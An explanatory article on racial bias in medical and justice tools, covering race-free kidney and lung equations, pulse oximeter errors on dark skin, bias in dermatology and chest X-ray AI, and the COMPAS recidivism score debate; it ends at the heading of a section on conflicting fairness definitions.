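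A lower lung test result can increase disability pay because it can lead to a more severe impairment rating. Black workers and veterans would tend to gain, while some others would receive lower ratings and less pay. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which had quickly adopted the race-free kidney formula, paused the change to lung tests and asked for more evidence on both surgery and benefits. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues propose a phased transition and want Black patients whom the old norms disadvantaged to have the option of a new impairment rating, much as the kidney policy corrected waiting times. Three of these four researchers had already persuaded the American Medical Association's editorial panel to adopt race-neutral norms in July 2024. A year later, the change had not reached the published guide, and rules at the VA and two federal occupational safety agencies still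 required race-based equations in certain programmes.

Laboratories have also been slow to switch. In a survey of 66 lung clinicians, about half said their laboratories used GLI Global, and 64% agreed with the recommendation to adopt it. Only half correctly answered two questions about how it would change results. The response rate was 29% and most respondents worked in academic medicine, so Vyas and Levy think national adoption may be lower.

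### The case for keeping race

Some supporters of race adjustment saw it as a way to treat Black patients better. David Jones, a Harvard professor who studies the culture of medicine, told The Markup (*Is the patient Black?*, 2025) that many of these tools began as well-meaning attempts at personalised medicine, but that their makers had not checked carefully enough how the tools worked in practice.

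The most serious objection to removing race is that it may make the formulas less accurate. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies that reached different conclusions. Inker and colleagues refitted the CKD-EPI formula without race and found that it assigned patients to the correct disease stage about as often as before, with a modest bias. Hsu and colleagues found that leaving out race produced larger errors, even after they accounted for other influences on creatinine.

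The size of the error also depends on how ill the patients are. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* compared estimated with measured GFR in Black patients whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. Their measured GFR averaged 31.8. The 2009 formula gave an average of 34.9 with the race multiplier and 30.1 without it, so the multiplier made the average error larger. Patients in this range are the closest to needing a transplant. The comparison did not include the refitted 2021 formula, which gives somewhat higher estimates than the 2009 formula without the multiplier.

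Removing race may have little effect on doctors' ability to predict whose kidneys will fail. *Kidney function and kidney failure prediction in a large multiethnic population* (Diao, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) tested four formulas on 1.9 million Israeli adults. When comparing a patient whose kidneys later failed with one whose kidneys did not, the formulas ranked the first as higher risk 84.6% to 86.2% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But the formulas put different numbers of people below the cut-off for chronic kidney disease, so the share of adults classified as having it ranged from 8.5% with the 2021 US formula to 10.8% with a race-free European one.

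Leaders of the European Renal Association recommended against the 2021 US formula, partly because of population differences between Europe and the United States. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the 2009 and 2021 formulas in a multiethnic European population. With the 2009 formula, participants of African Surinamese and Ghanaian origin had estimates 3 to 5 points higher than those of non-African descent. With the 2021 formula, their estimates were 9 to 10 points lower. These comparisons do not show which formula is closer to real kidney function.

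One option is to measure cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle. Both Inker's and Hsu's teams saw promise in it. The accuracy of formulas based on cystatin C was not associated with a patient's recorded race.

Drug dosing is another reason for caution. The kidneys clear many drugs, so a patient with a lower eGFR may get a smaller dose or not get the drug at all. If the estimate is too low, the treatment may be too weak. But US pharmacists have mainly used an older formula, Cockcroft-Gault, which never included race. Its developers based it on 249 men at a Canadian hospital. The National Kidney Foundation describes these men as white, while Mohottige and colleagues say their race was not reported.

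On June 1, 2026, five pharmacy organisations joined the National Kidney Foundation (2026) in calling for a switch from Cockcroft-Gault to the 2021 formula for drug dosing in adults. Laboratories report eGFR for a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres, so the groups recommend adjusting it to the patient's own size. A patient with an eGFR of 50 and a surface area of 2.1 square metres has an adjusted value of 50 × 2.1 ÷ 1.73, or about 61 millilitres per minute. Evidence from four kinds of antibiotics suggests that the adjusted value predicts how fast the body clears them better than Cockcroft-Gault does. The statement allows exceptions for trials of drugs where a small dosing error can be dangerous. The foundation's guidance also recommends measuring kidney function directly when a decision needs greater accuracy. This is a good case for replacing Cockcroft-Gault, but it does not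 show that the 2021 formula gives Black patients better doses than the race-adjusted formula would.

Some opponents also argued that changing a formula would not end racial disparities in kidney disease, and a Stanford study supports that argument. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024) compared care before and after Stanford's health system adopted the 2021 formula in December 2021. It found no change in referrals or visits to kidney specialists, either overall or among Black patients, in records of about 547,000 adults from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*.

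A small effect would have been hard to detect in this study because only 5% of its patients were recorded as Black, according to Cusick and colleagues, and anyone with a creatinine test could be included, however healthy their kidneys. The result is still compatible with the rise in transplants, because the waiting list uses a fixed cut-off and the OPTN ordered every transplant centre to correct past results. Referrals depend on doctors' judgement and on whether patients can get to a specialist, so a modest change in eGFR may make little difference to them.

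### How far other specialties have moved

Vyas and Levy count at least eight clinical algorithms that have stopped using race since 2020. One of them, a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean, has had a race-free version since 2021. Philadelphia-area health systems have removed race from that calculator, from kidney and lung tests, and from guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024).

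Heart medicine made a larger change in March 2026, when new US guidelines replaced a risk calculator that asked for the patient's race with PREVENT, a set of equations that researchers derived and validated using data from 6 million people. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), the doctor LaShyra Nolen welcomes the equations as fairer and more accurate. However, they can include a patient's ZIP code, which can act as a proxy for race. Nolen also notes that high blood pressure guidelines stopped recommending separate treatment for Black patients in 2025, but that some doctors have not changed their practice and race-based guidelines for heart failure remain.

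Many other tools still use race. A March 2025 count cited by The Markup found race or ethnicity in 42 risk calculators, guidance on 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory tests and one therapy recommendation. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) lists cancer care, urology and hormone medicine among the fields whose standards draw on research that uses race or ethnicity. A federal nondiscrimination rule has added legal pressure since May 2025, and by November 2026 a growing number of specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

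Race is harder to remove from AI models that learn from past records. *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026) argues that deleting the race variable is not enough, because the historical data may still reflect the old bias. For example, a model trained on kidney records from before 2021 could learn from referral decisions that doctors based partly on race-adjusted estimates, even if its developers deleted every patient's race from the data.

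## How do medical devices and images carry racial bias into AI?

Sensor readings and scans can still reflect a patient's race after it is deleted from the medical record. A device that shines light through the skin can give different readings for two equally ill patients with different skin tones, and a model that uses those readings will reproduce the error. Image classifiers can fail on dark skin because their training pictures mostly showed light skin. They can also detect a patient's race from an X-ray and use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis.

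### Why oximeters miss low oxygen in dark skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the tissue and compares how much of each is absorbed, because haemoglobin absorbs them differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Melanin also absorbs some of the light. In experiments on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment made the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen, which fits reports that the device's overestimate of saturation grows as oxygen falls.

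Researchers had reported racial differences in oximeter readings for about 30 years before a US study in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, measured how often the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels. The study compared oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which would reassure most doctors, with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. At the University of Michigan Hospital, the true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of these cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In older intensive care records from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

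That comparison used recorded race as a proxy for skin colour and used measurements that hospitals had already taken. Later studies measured skin tone directly. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) report the largest described here, EXAKT, in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five models of fingertip oximeter on 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. The National Health Service had given people these models to use at home during the pandemic. Staff took each reading immediately before drawing arterial blood, and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records reflected colour.

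The five devices read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin at the same true saturation. Even a difference this small can matter, because the health service told home users to seek medical help at 94% or below. If two patients both have a true saturation of 92%, and the device shows 94% for the one with light skin and 95% for the one with dark skin, only the patient with light skin would call a doctor.

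The false negative rate, meaning the share of readings above 94% when the true oxygen saturation was 92% or lower, ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin, depending on the device, and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common with dark skin. The device also mattered a great deal, since the worst one missed low oxygen in light skin more often than the best one did in dark skin.

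*Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) found a similar pattern in data from OpenOximetry, using a cut-off of 90%. The oximeter missed low oxygen in 6.6% of observations in people with light skin, 6.2% with medium skin and 18.9% with dark skin.

Some studies have found much less bias in pulse oximeters. EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco, found that oximeters usually read too low, by a median of 1.7 points, and that dark skin raised the reading by only 0.5 points compared with light skin. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that only 20% of readings were too high, but that these were more likely in patients who were Black, had dark skin or had low oxygen. EXAKT helps explain this. All five of its devices read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones, so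 when dark skin raises the reading further, it reduces the error in healthy patients but increases it in sick ones. An average over mostly well-oxygenated patients can therefore hide how much oximeters overestimate oxygen in dark-skinned patients whose levels are low.

*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* found no clinically significant difference by skin pigmentation at one hospital with one advanced device, but 90% of its measurements came from patients at the lighter end of the scale. *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones* (Shryock, 2025) reports the company's announcement that its oximeters missed no cases of dangerously low oxygen in a study of 50 intensive care patients of all skin tones. Only 16% of blood samples in EXAKT had oxygen levels of 92% or below, so a study of 50 patients may include few low readings. EXAKT is also limited because it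 tested home devices, not the oximeters hospitals normally use, on critically ill people, whose poor circulation can worsen the error.

The amount of harm caused by the missed readings is less certain. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* used records from five US databases and found that patients with hidden low oxygen had similar organ function to other patients at the time of the blood test, but later had worse organ function and were more likely to die in hospital. A later review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, could not draw firm conclusions about racial differences in the resulting harm because there were few studies and they measured different outcomes.

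### From a wrong reading to a wrong score

In sleep medicine, the error affects the score used to grade sleep apnoea, in which a person's breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during the night. Clinics grade the illness by counting these events, and often count one only if the oximeter records a large enough drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes an analysis of two US cohorts in which researchers first identified events from airflow. The share of these events that met the usual criterion, a 4% drop in oxygen, was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other.

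Suppose a Black patient has 18 countable events an hour and the oximeter misses a fifth of them. The clinic records about 14 and classes the sleep apnoea as mild, because moderate starts at 15. When the researchers scored severity by the heart's response instead, they found no comparable racial difference. Among Black participants, the heart-based score was associated with later heart disease or death, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with either. This suggests that the oximeter, rather than milder illness, produced the lower counts.

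The same error can enter a hospital model that predicts deterioration through both its inputs and its labels. If oxygen saturation is an input, a patient with dark skin may get a lower risk score than an equally ill patient with light skin. If the label is also an oximeter reading, such as a fall below 90%, the model is trained to treat patients as stable when the device missed their low oxygen. As with Impact Pro, an audit against those labels would not detect the error. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 review for clinicians, warns that the problem affects every AI model that takes in oxygen saturation. *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* argues more broadly that training on biased measurements lets a fault in one device affect many automated decisions.

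*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) shows why subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings fails. A fixed correction shifts the average reading, but readings also scatter differently around the average in each racial group, so even after the averages match, the device detects low oxygen better in one group than in the other. The correction would also add a race adjustment to the device while doctors are removing such adjustments from their formulas, and recorded race is a crude guide to skin tone. Ali Azarbarzin, who led the sleep study, wants better measurements for everyone and does not propose separate thresholds by race.

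### Slow progress on device rules

The FDA warned in February 2021 that skin pigmentation could affect pulse oximeter readings, and then held two expert meetings. It published draft guidance in January 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. The draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends that manufacturers test a new device on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups. The international standard requires observations from only ten people and has no skin-tone requirement.

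The draft also changes how manufacturers should judge the results. The usual measure, called accuracy root mean square or ARMS, combines random scatter with systematic error, or bias:

ARMS² = scatter² + bias²

If a device's readings scatter by 2.5 points and have no bias, its ARMS is 2.5. A bias of 1 point in patients with dark skin raises the ARMS for that group to √(6.25 + 1), or about 2.7, so the device stays under the recommended limit of 3 in both groups. This is why Martin and colleagues found no consistent difference in ARMS by skin tone even though the false negative rates differed several-fold. The draft therefore also limits the difference in bias between skin tones to less than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

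Martin and colleagues consider the 1.5-point limit too loose because it is about as large as the biggest difference they measured. A device could meet it and still miss low oxygen far more often in patients with dark skin. The old measure also remains common in marketing. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that in July 2026 Philips advertised a newly cleared sensor as having an ARMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That is a good overall result, but it does not show how often the sensor misses low oxygen in each group.

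The guidance is still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it among documents "under construction" and not on either of the agency's two priority lists. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA moved it up to the second-tier list for fiscal 2027, which covers documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Until the FDA finalizes the draft, its 2013 guidance stands, and even the final version will not be binding on manufacturers. Britain's regulator does not approve devices directly, and it expects but does not require compliance with the international standard.

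### Skin classifiers that saw too little dark skin

Many skin diseases look different on dark skin. Redness, for example, may appear purple or brown, or be hard to see. A classifier trained on few pictures of dark skin may not learn to recognize these differences, but its overall accuracy may still look good if the test pictures also show mostly light skin.

*A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* cites a 2022 study in *Science Advances* by Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues, who tested how well three well-known classifiers could tell malignant from benign skin growths. They used 656 photographs of light, medium and dark skin from Stanford clinics, and a biopsy had confirmed each diagnosis. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.61 and 0.72 on the lightest skin and between 0.50 and 0.57 on the darkest. Their scores across all the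 photographs were 27% to 36% lower than in their developers' own tests. Some of that drop came from uncommon diseases, which the classifiers also handled badly.

Dermatologists looking at the same photographs were also less accurate on dark skin. Developers often use dermatologists' opinions as training labels, so adding more pictures of dark skin would help less if experts mislabelled more of them. Developers therefore also need biopsies or some other check on the diagnosis.

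The researchers then retrained two of the models on part of the new collection, and the performance gap between light and dark skin closed. This supports missing data as the main cause, since the models could learn the task once they had suitable examples. But the researchers tested the retrained models on pictures from the same clinics, so the models may not do as well elsewhere. The experiment also predates the current generation of image models. The 2026 clinicians' review still lists weaker performance on dark skin as a problem for dermatology AI trained mainly on light skin.

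### Reading race from an X-ray

Image models trained to predict patients' recorded race can do so accurately from chest X-rays, even though these do not show skin colour and radiologists cannot reliably tell race from them. *Reading Race* (2021), an early version of a study that Judy Gichoya and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, found that this held for X-rays from datasets the models had not trained on. Models also succeeded with mammograms, chest CT scans, and X-rays of limbs and necks. In the published version, the scores for X-rays were between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

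The researchers tried to find out what cue the models used to predict race. Body mass index, the pattern of diseases and breast density each predicted it only slightly better than chance. The models could still predict race when the team blurred the images or filtered them until a person could hardly tell that they were X-rays. These tests ruled out some simple explanations but did not identify the cue.

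Models can pick up race without being trained to look for it. The team took a network trained to recognise whether two X-rays came from the same patient and tested whether its internal features could predict race. The scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.90. In 2024, William Lotter reported part of the explanation in *Nature Communications*. In the public datasets, technicians had taken and processed chest X-rays differently across racial groups, and models used those differences. Reducing their influence narrowed the racial gap in missed disease.

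A model that can detect a patient's race does harm when it uses race in place of evidence of disease. Suppose that in one hospital's records, doctors found disease in 60% of X-rays from one group and 40% from another, perhaps because the second group had more routine scans. If a model trained on these records can tell which group a patient belongs to, and the X-ray shows a faint shadow that could be disease or nothing, it will tend to report disease for the first group and a clear result for the second. This makes it more accurate across that hospital's patients as a whole, but it will miss more cases in the second group when the signs of disease are faint. The models that used knee X-rays to predict who avoided beer took a similar shortcut.

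### Missed disease in chest X-rays

In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that chest X-ray models missed disease more often in groups that already had poorer access to care. They trained models on three large public collections and on a combined set, then counted how often each model returned "no finding" for a patient whose record listed a disease. Such an error could make a sick person wait longer for care. It was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

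The models were research versions and were not in hospital use. Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker replied in the same journal in 2022 that flaws in the datasets could produce a similar pattern. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and both the software and the radiologists may have made more mistakes for some groups. The groups also differed in age and in how common disease was, which affects the error rates that a single threshold produces. These objections make it harder to say how much of the gap comes from the models, but a hospital that used one of them with the same threshold for everyone would still see the gap.

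A newer kind of model learns from X-rays paired with doctors' reports instead of separate labels, which avoids one source of labelling error. In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested one such model, CheXzero, on five datasets from different countries. The model matched specialists in overall accuracy but missed disease more often in disadvantaged groups, especially in Black women. These gaps were larger than those of the radiologists who read the same images.

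### Why repairs fail at the next hospital

If models use race as a shortcut, developers can try to prevent it. One method gives extra weight during training to the group with the most errors. Another adds a second network, which is trained to predict the patient's race from the first network's internal features, and penalises the first network whenever the prediction is correct.

Yang and other colleagues tested such methods in a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study, training thousands of models on images of chests, skin and eyes. The models whose features revealed more about patients' race, sex or age tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. This correlation does not prove that the demographic information caused every gap, and some of that information is medically useful, since age, for example, affects the risk of many diseases.

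The corrections could narrow the gaps with little loss of accuracy when the researchers tested the models on new patients from the same source as the training data. But when they tested corrected chest X-ray models on datasets from other hospitals, the gaps often returned, and the model that had been fairest on the original data often no longer was.

In the earlier example of the two groups, a correction trained at the first hospital learns to offset a 60–40 difference in recorded disease. At a second hospital, the rates may be equal or reversed, the machines may leave different traces in the images, and radiologists may describe the same shadow in other words. The correction then offsets the first hospital's pattern instead of the local one. Models that carried less demographic information had less that could fail in this way, and they tended to stay fairer in new hospitals. Yang's team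 therefore found it better to choose the model with the least demographic information than the one with the smallest gap between groups at the original hospital. That rule did not work every time, so a buyer would still have to check the model on its own patients.

Kun-Hsing Yu's group at Harvard Medical School tested models that diagnose cancer from microscope slides of tissue, and reported in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025 that accuracy differed between demographic groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The group then trained the models to concentrate on differences between cancers and ignore differences between groups of patients, which removed about 88% of the disparities. The gaps also shrank in datasets from other institutions, so the improvement may transfer to new settings. The tests used stored slides, so they could not measure whether patients received better diagnoses.

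## Was the COMPAS risk score biased against Black defendants?

The best-known dispute over racial bias in a court tool began when ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016), an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. *Machine Bias* reported that among defendants who had no new arrest within two years, 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people had received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a higher score predicted a new arrest about equally well for both groups. Both claims were correct, and they remained correct after a serious mistake was later found in the data. *Machine Bias* also claimed that COMPAS scored Black defendants higher than white defendants with similar records, but the evidence for that is weaker.

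### What goes into a COMPAS score

The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. Staff take some answers from criminal records and get the rest from the defendant, including how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. Each risk score uses only some of the items. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces the company's outline of the violence score. The score is a weighted sum of five parts: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance (for example, being on probation at the time of the offence), and problems with education and work. Race is not one of the five parts. The software compares the sum with those of a reference population and converts it into a number from 1 to 10.

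Northpointe has never published the weights in the COMPAS formula. The company gave ProPublica the basics of the formula the day before *Machine Bias* appeared, but withheld the calculations as proprietary. This secrecy can make mistakes hard to correct. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after the authorities had refused him parole. He could not get the decision changed, because he could not show that the error had affected his score. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged the use of a secret formula in his sentencing and lost.

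By 2018, courts and corrections agencies had used COMPAS on more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In Broward County, most defendants answered the COMPAS questionnaire within a day of entering jail. Each received at least three scores, which rated their risk of committing any new offence, committing a violent offence and missing a hearing. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

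### The error rates in Broward County

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and looked up their court records through April 1, 2016. They counted a new offence as recidivism if it led to a jail booking within two years, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. They matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, which produced wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

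The main comparison covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. ProPublica counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk", which combined the company's medium and high categories. It chose this threshold because, according to the company's guide, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
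|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Both kinds of error therefore favoured white defendants. White defendants who were not arrested again were less likely than their Black counterparts to be rated higher risk, and those who were arrested again were more likely to be rated low risk.

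Angwin and colleagues illustrated the pattern with two people arrested for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery, who had shoplifted tools, scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges, while he was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. The journalists chose these cases for their contrast, so they don't show how common such mistakes were.

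### The replies from the company and from researchers

The company, now called Equivant, argued in its *Response to ProPublica* that the error rates the journalists used did not account for the two groups' different base rates, and that this led to "a false conclusion of racial bias". In the sample, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. The company wanted to know what share of defendants with higher scores had no new arrest.

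Of the Black defendants with a higher score, 37% (805 of 2,174) were not arrested again, compared with 41% (349 of 854) of the white defendants. On that measure, COMPAS erred slightly more often against white defendants, the opposite of what ProPublica's error rates showed for the same people. ProPublica had published the figures for both measures.

Three researchers outside the company came to its conclusion in September 2016. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed 5,278 Black and white defendants from the same data. They said that they were not endorsing COMPAS, but worried that a faulty study could halt reforms meant to reduce imprisonment. They tested whether the score was calibrated:

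| COMPAS category | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve predictions of new arrests. The score also ranked people about equally well within each group. When comparing a defendant who was arrested again with one who was not, it rated the first as higher risk 70% of the time if both were Black and 69% of the time if both were white.

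The violence score was less consistent across races. Among people in its high category, 47% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants had a new arrest for violence. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for score, age and sex. If the difference was real, the score understated Black defendants' chance of such an arrest, whereas the usual complaint is that COMPAS overstates their risk.

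Flores and colleagues also criticised the error rates themselves, but less convincingly. They pointed out that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County was using the scales on those defendants, so the journalists had tested the tool as the county used it. They also objected to combining the medium and high categories. When they counted only high scores as a prediction of rearrest, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the rates grew.

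Different measures matter more to judges and defendants. A judge needs to know what a score of 7 means, which the company's measure addresses. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about the false positive rate, because a higher score could mean a higher bond or a stay in jail. Using the same Broward data, Chouldechova (2016) argued in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a score without predictive bias can still have a disparate impact, depending on how courts use it. When base rates differ this much, an imperfect score cannot equalise all of these measures at once.

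Other ways of predicting recidivism produce similar racial gaps in error rates. ProPublica took its method from a 2006 study that tested a different commercial score on 532 men in a work-release programme. That score wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as "unfair" in Broward County as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, because Black defendants there tended to be younger. The gap in COMPAS's error rates is real, but it does not show that Northpointe built an unusually biased tool.

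### A mistake in the two-year sample

The Broward data became a standard test for research on fairness, but for three years nobody seems to have noticed a mistake in how the sample was selected. Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the dates when defendants were scored (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so a two-year study should have excluded everyone scored after April 1, 2014. ProPublica's journalists excluded those people only if they had no new arrest.

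The sample wrongly included 998 people, all of whom had a new arrest. Removing them lowers the share of people with a new arrest from 45.1% to 36.2%. For example, suppose two people received scores in October 2014, and the police arrested one of them again that December. The records cover only 18 months for each of them. The person with the new arrest stayed in the sample, but the other was left out.

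| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 44.9% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The journalists' central finding holds despite the mistake. The false positive rates do not change, because the mistake added only people with a new arrest. The false negative rates hardly change, because 62% of the 998 extra people had a higher score, almost the same as the 63% among the others who had a new arrest.

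Correcting the mistake does change the predictive values. About half of the white defendants with a higher score had no new arrest, so a higher score predicted rearrest less well than either side had thought. The gap between the two groups grew from four percentage points to six, with a higher score more often followed by an arrest for Black defendants, but the values are still fairly close. This leaves Northpointe's main argument largely intact. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had spotted the mistake, so the rearrest rates in both replies were too high.

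Correcting the dates leaves other problems. Some people's scores may still be matched to someone else's court record, and Barenstein could not explain a sharp drop in the number of assessments in June and July 2013. All the figures also count arrests rather than crimes.

### Did similar defendants get different scores?

Different error rates do not show that COMPAS scored similar people differently, so ProPublica tested this with a logistic regression that adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was later arrested again. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for general recidivism, and 77% more likely to get one for violent recidivism.

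Rudin and colleagues argue that this result may come from adjusting poorly for age. COMPAS gives young people higher scores, and Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average. If a regression captures only part of the effect of age, some of the rest can look like an effect of race.

To estimate the effect of age, the researchers looked at the lowest raw score at each age. These scores mostly belonged to people with no earlier record, for whom age should matter more than anything else. The lowest scores fell quickly until about age 33, more slowly until 50, and more slowly still after that, rather than in the straight line that the company's documentation implied. The researchers subtracted this estimated age effect from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history, with and without race. Adding race barely helped, reducing the typical error of their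 best model from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

They say the journalists assumed a straight-line effect of age, but the published regression grouped defendants as under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45. Their underlying objection still applies, since that model treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age.

The researchers had no answers to the 22 questions about education, work and drug use, and their reconstruction left much of the score unexplained. Those answers could be related to race, as the researchers suspected. Only the company can check whether the researchers recovered the real formula. The regression is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS penalised Black defendants beyond what their age and record would predict, but the reconstruction does not rule out such a penalty.

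Rudin and colleagues see the difficulty of settling this point as the main argument against COMPAS. They also found people with long criminal records and very low scores, including a man with a history of cocaine trafficking and felony battery who scored 1. They could not tell whether someone had entered his data incorrectly or the formula had worked as intended. Typing errors also happen with simple, public tools, but a defendant's lawyer can check a public score by recalculating it.

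### Untrained people and a two-variable model

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted recidivism more accurately than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. Participants recruited online read short descriptions of Broward defendants, with details such as age, sex and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. Their combined answers were right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, and the difference was not statistically significant. The participants' mistakes also differed by race much as COMPAS's did, even when the descriptions left race out.

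The researchers then built a simple model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. It predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

Equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the researchers were wrong to describe COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. It said most of the questions identify needs, such as help with a drug problem, and do not affect the risk score. It also objected that the study had not tested its models on an independent sample. The first point is consistent with the documentation that Rudin and colleagues used, which lists 26 questions and two age variables for the general recidivism score. But even if COMPAS uses 28 inputs rather than 137, a model with two inputs did about as well.

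Overall accuracy is also an easy test to pass. In Barenstein's corrected sample, 64% of defendants had no new arrest, so predicting no new arrest for everyone would have been right 64% of the time. With a threshold of 5, COMPAS was right 66% of the time. The score is more useful for ranking defendants than for sorting them into two groups.

In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But in three other datasets, algorithms predicted better than people, especially when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get immediate feedback, so the original experiment probably made human prediction look better than it would be in court. The two studies give courts a reason to prefer simpler formulas to COMPAS, but not to abandon statistical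 prediction.

### COMPAS today

Hundreds of US jurisdictions use COMPAS for pretrial, sentencing or prison decisions, according to Severson, but the sources for that estimate date from 2009 and 2019. The weights used to calculate COMPAS scores are still secret.

At the New Mexico jail that Severson studied, staff use COMPAS to help decide how closely to guard people already in custody. They complete the assessment within 72 hours of admission and use it to assign a security level. They can override the level for any of 14 approved reasons, and did so in about 4.8% of cases. Severson used 40,170 bookings from 2021 to 2024 to test whether the levels predicted misconduct inside the jail. The study compared results by age and sex but not by race, so it cannot show whether the error gap found in Broward County also exists at this jail.

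## Why do definitions of fairness conflict?

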